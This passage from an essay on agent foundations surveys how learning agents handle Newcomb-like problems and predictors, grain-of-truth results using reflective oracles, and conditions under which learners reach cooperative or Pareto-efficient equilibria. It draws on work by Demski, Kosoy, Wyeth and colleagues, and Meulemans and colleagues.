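Demski proposed instead that the agent learn by thinking. Suppose two programs receive each other's source code and have some time to think before they play a game. The agent can spend the first part of that time on smaller problems of the same kind, chosen at random and simple enough to work out completely. It tries only to maximise its score in each game separately, but over many games it can still learn which ways of deciding work well.

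For example, suppose the agent has an hour to think and the predictor can follow only the first minute. The agent spends 30 seconds on a thousand miniature versions of Newcomb's problem, each with a miniature predictor. It finds that programs that make a final decision to take one box while their predictor can still follow them get $1,000,000, and that programs that decide later get $1,000. So after 50 seconds it decides to take one box, and the predictor sees this and fills the box. If the agent had taken two minutes to notice the pattern, it would have been too late to affect the prediction, and its best option would have been to take both boxes and get $1,000.

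Demski summed up the idea as "in logical time, all games are iterated games." An agent that learns this way has had many tries before its first real one. Demski compared this to chess, where a player who knows the rules can improve by playing against herself, limited by her thinking time rather than by the number of real games she plays.

The early decision has to be final, though. Otherwise, the agent could take both boxes after the first minute and get another $1,000, and a predictor that expects this will leave the first box empty. When Kosoy objected that a powerful agent could do the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, Demski replied that it has no special motive to do so. That is true when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, but when it expects the agent to take one, the agent can gain $1,000 by taking both.

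The agent also has to find the similar problems for itself. Demski adopted a criterion from Jack Gallagher that we should analyse a decision problem as one in a sequence, but not tell the agent what the sequence is. If we chose the sequence, we would be giving the agent our own interpretation of its situation. An earlier theory of Demski's broke this rule. It rated strategies by their average performance so far, so its advice depended on which training problems somebody had chosen.

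*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a simpler method. The agent chooses its policy using the beliefs of a logical inductor that has done very little computation. The inductor has not yet worked out the prediction, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on the policy. This method handles the agent-simulates-predictor problem correctly, but the post calls it "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight.

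### Kosoy's doubts, and her construction

Kosoy was never convinced that an agent should have to solve the purely logical version of the problem. She had once joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." No agent can influence this program, and it would be absurd to count its comment as a prediction. A weak enough predictor differs little from this program. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is too weak, and was willing to require only the versions that involve learning.

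She also thought that an agent could learn to commit early without formal logic. Her proposal, *Turing reinforcement learning*, connects an ordinary learner to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. Newcomb's problem becomes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the predictor cooperates if it expects the agent to. Let each player get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Each round goes as follows:

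1. The predictor sees the agent's internal state, along with any random bits it will use.
2. It simulates the agent. This works as long as the agent doesn't run any programs that are too expensive for the predictor.
3. If the simulation fails, the predictor may guess wrong. For example, it might defect by default.
4. The predictor cooperates if it predicts cooperation and defects if it predicts defection.

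The agent can learn the partial hypothesis "if I run no programs that need a lot of computation and I cooperate, the predictor cooperates." Acting on this hypothesis guarantees $3 a round, which is the most the agent can get if it can't exploit the predictor, so an agent with low regret will cooperate. To do this, it must give up simulating the predictor, because the predictor doesn't have enough computing power to simulate an agent that is simulating it.

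The agent could also learn exactly how the predictor's move depends on the agent's internal state. This belief is much more detailed, but it guarantees only $1 because it doesn't specify what state the agent will be in. As in XOR blackmail, a true hypothesis that guarantees less has no effect on what the agent ends up doing.

Kosoy's agent can also learn by calculating before it observes. Suppose a short program determines which lever of a machine will pay in each round, but takes an hour to run, and the agent has only a minute between rounds. The agent can learn this program from a few pulls, because it is simple, but can't run it in time. A much longer program gives the same answers in a second, but learning it from pulls alone would take far more rounds. The agent can instead use its spare time to run both programs on many inputs, learn that they agree, and then use the fast one. Kosoy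 called the idea "rather half-baked" and hadn't worked out the details, but she thought it could lead to a precise guarantee with separate requirements for physical and mathematical samples.

She also found that a single game between programs can resemble a repeated one. Suppose each program keeps a current answer, which it can change as it runs, and at every step there is a small chance that the game stops and the current answers become final. A program can then start by answering "cooperate", simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's answers. If the copying takes ten steps and the chance of stopping is one in a thousand per step, then against an opponent that always answers "defect", the game stops while this program is still answering "cooperate" only 1% of the time. The opponent averages about $1.03, when it could have had $3 by cooperating.

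### What counts as experience

Kosoy asked how an agent that never went through a training sequence could figure out the rules of chess. Demski agreed that it couldn't. He claimed only that an agent could know the rules, perhaps from indirect information, and learn to play well by thinking. Kosoy lets an agent learn from the results of programs. In both views, the agent needs experience of the world to learn what problem it is in, but can learn something about what to do by calculation. They disagree about whether the theory should also include formal logic, which Kosoy thought had no proven connection to earning rewards.

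Whether an agent can learn the beliefs that a decision theory assumes therefore depends on what counts as experience. A player who meets a predictor once can't learn from physical rounds alone that deciding early is better, but if calculations also count, she may have thousands of relevant results before she sees the boxes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) treats betting on remote digits of π and playing against other agents as the same kind of problem. Its agents repeatedly test every hypothesis they can compute efficiently and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards.

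But the player can't learn from a calculation that the predictor she faces resembles the ones in her calculations. She has to get that belief from other experience or from her prior.

### When every player is learning

The predictors so far have had nothing to gain or lose. When Alice and Bob are both learning agents, each has to learn about someone who is learning about them. In 2019, Kosoy described cooperation between such agents as the only class of problems she was genuinely unsure how to handle. She thought researchers should probably start with the grain of truth problem, which game theorists Kalai and Lehrer raised in 1993. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the strategies that learn best against others in the class.

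*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that contains a best reply to any belief about which of them the opponent is using. Each strategy either always cooperates or cooperates until a certain round and defects from then on, except that it defects forever once either player has defected. If Alice is sure that Bob plans to start defecting in round 10, her best reply is to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class covers only one known game, and its strategies can do very little. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large for any useful prior.

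Larger classes run into the difficulty that Kosoy raised about powerful agents. If Alice tries to predict Bob and do the opposite, while Bob tries to predict Alice and copy her, neither can finish the calculation. Wyeth and colleagues use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even when the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output A or B, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer half the time, which makes the program equally likely to output A or B.

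With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as best strategies for players with any reasonable prior over the class. They prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Players who don't know the game also approach an equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. These strategies are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to them but can't compute how close any guess is.

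Wyeth and colleagues present this as a general solution. Kosoy and Pathak count work with reflective oracles as progress but still consider the problem open. The theorems show that mutual learning is consistent in principle for a very rich class, but they don't provide a learner that anyone could run, which is what Kosoy and Pathak are looking for.

#### Should learners reach the best outcome?

Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, but both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a repeated game, cooperation can be an equilibrium too, so we can't infer how well learners will do just from knowing that they reach some equilibrium. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* proves a "folk theorem" about the strategies its learners can converge to, named after results in game theory that typically find a wide range of possible outcomes.

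Demski thought it reasonable to ask for more, namely an algorithm that reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, at least when it plays against others using the same algorithm. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. He knew of a strategy for repeated games that does this and also learns the best response to an environment without agents. However, it works only when payoffs aren't random, it is slow, and others can exploit it to some extent.

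Kosoy initially thought that a Nash equilibrium, or some refinement of it, was a more sensible goal. She wanted to know how similar two algorithms had to be before they cooperated, and what they would lose in other situations as a result. Later in the discussion, an idea about what she called *thermodynamic equilibria* moved her towards Demski's view. Roughly, these are equilibria that persist when players sometimes choose worse strategies, but less often the more they lose by it.

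She was fairly confident that a theorem could be proved for one case, in which players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are very patient and can react only to the opponent's last move. The only such equilibrium would then be mutual cooperation. Always defecting is unstable. If nearly everyone does it, a player who switches to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, loses $1 in the first round and nothing after that, while a player who switches to always cooperating loses $1 in every round. Most mistakes will therefore be tit for tat. When two players who make that mistake meet, they get $3 a round instead of $1, so always defecting is no longer the best strategy.

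Her "bold conjecture" extends this to a much wider range of games, in which each player's strategy has finitely many internal states. For patient players, every thermodynamic equilibrium would be Pareto-efficient. She thought the conjecture might have to exclude strategies that change a player's behaviour forever, like those in the small class that Wyeth and colleagues describe. Without some such limit, a repeated game can turn into a one-shot game. She didn't offer a proof, but thought that if the conjecture were true, there would be good hope of finding learners guaranteed to reach efficient outcomes.

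#### Learners that recognise themselves in others

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, get agents to cooperate by changing the form of each agent's beliefs. An agent's hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. It evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it, as an evidential decision theorist does. It therefore treats its choice as evidence about the actions of similar agents, such as other AI systems built from the same base model.

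In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability p, whichever option the agent picks. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The agent cooperates if p is above two thirds. Two identical copies that know they are identical will therefore cooperate even if they play only once.

The agent doesn't need to see the other's source code to form such a belief. Meulemans and colleagues give one version of the agent a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. The agent therefore starts out expecting some similarity, and experience can strengthen or weaken that expectation. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle to show that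 this version satisfies the grain of truth property.

Given that property, these agents come close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs become accurate about what happens, but they may be wrong about actions the agents never take. For example, two similar agents that start out thinking p is one half will both defect. They will then see that they always make the same choice when they defect, but they may not learn from this that they would also make the same choice if one of them cooperated.
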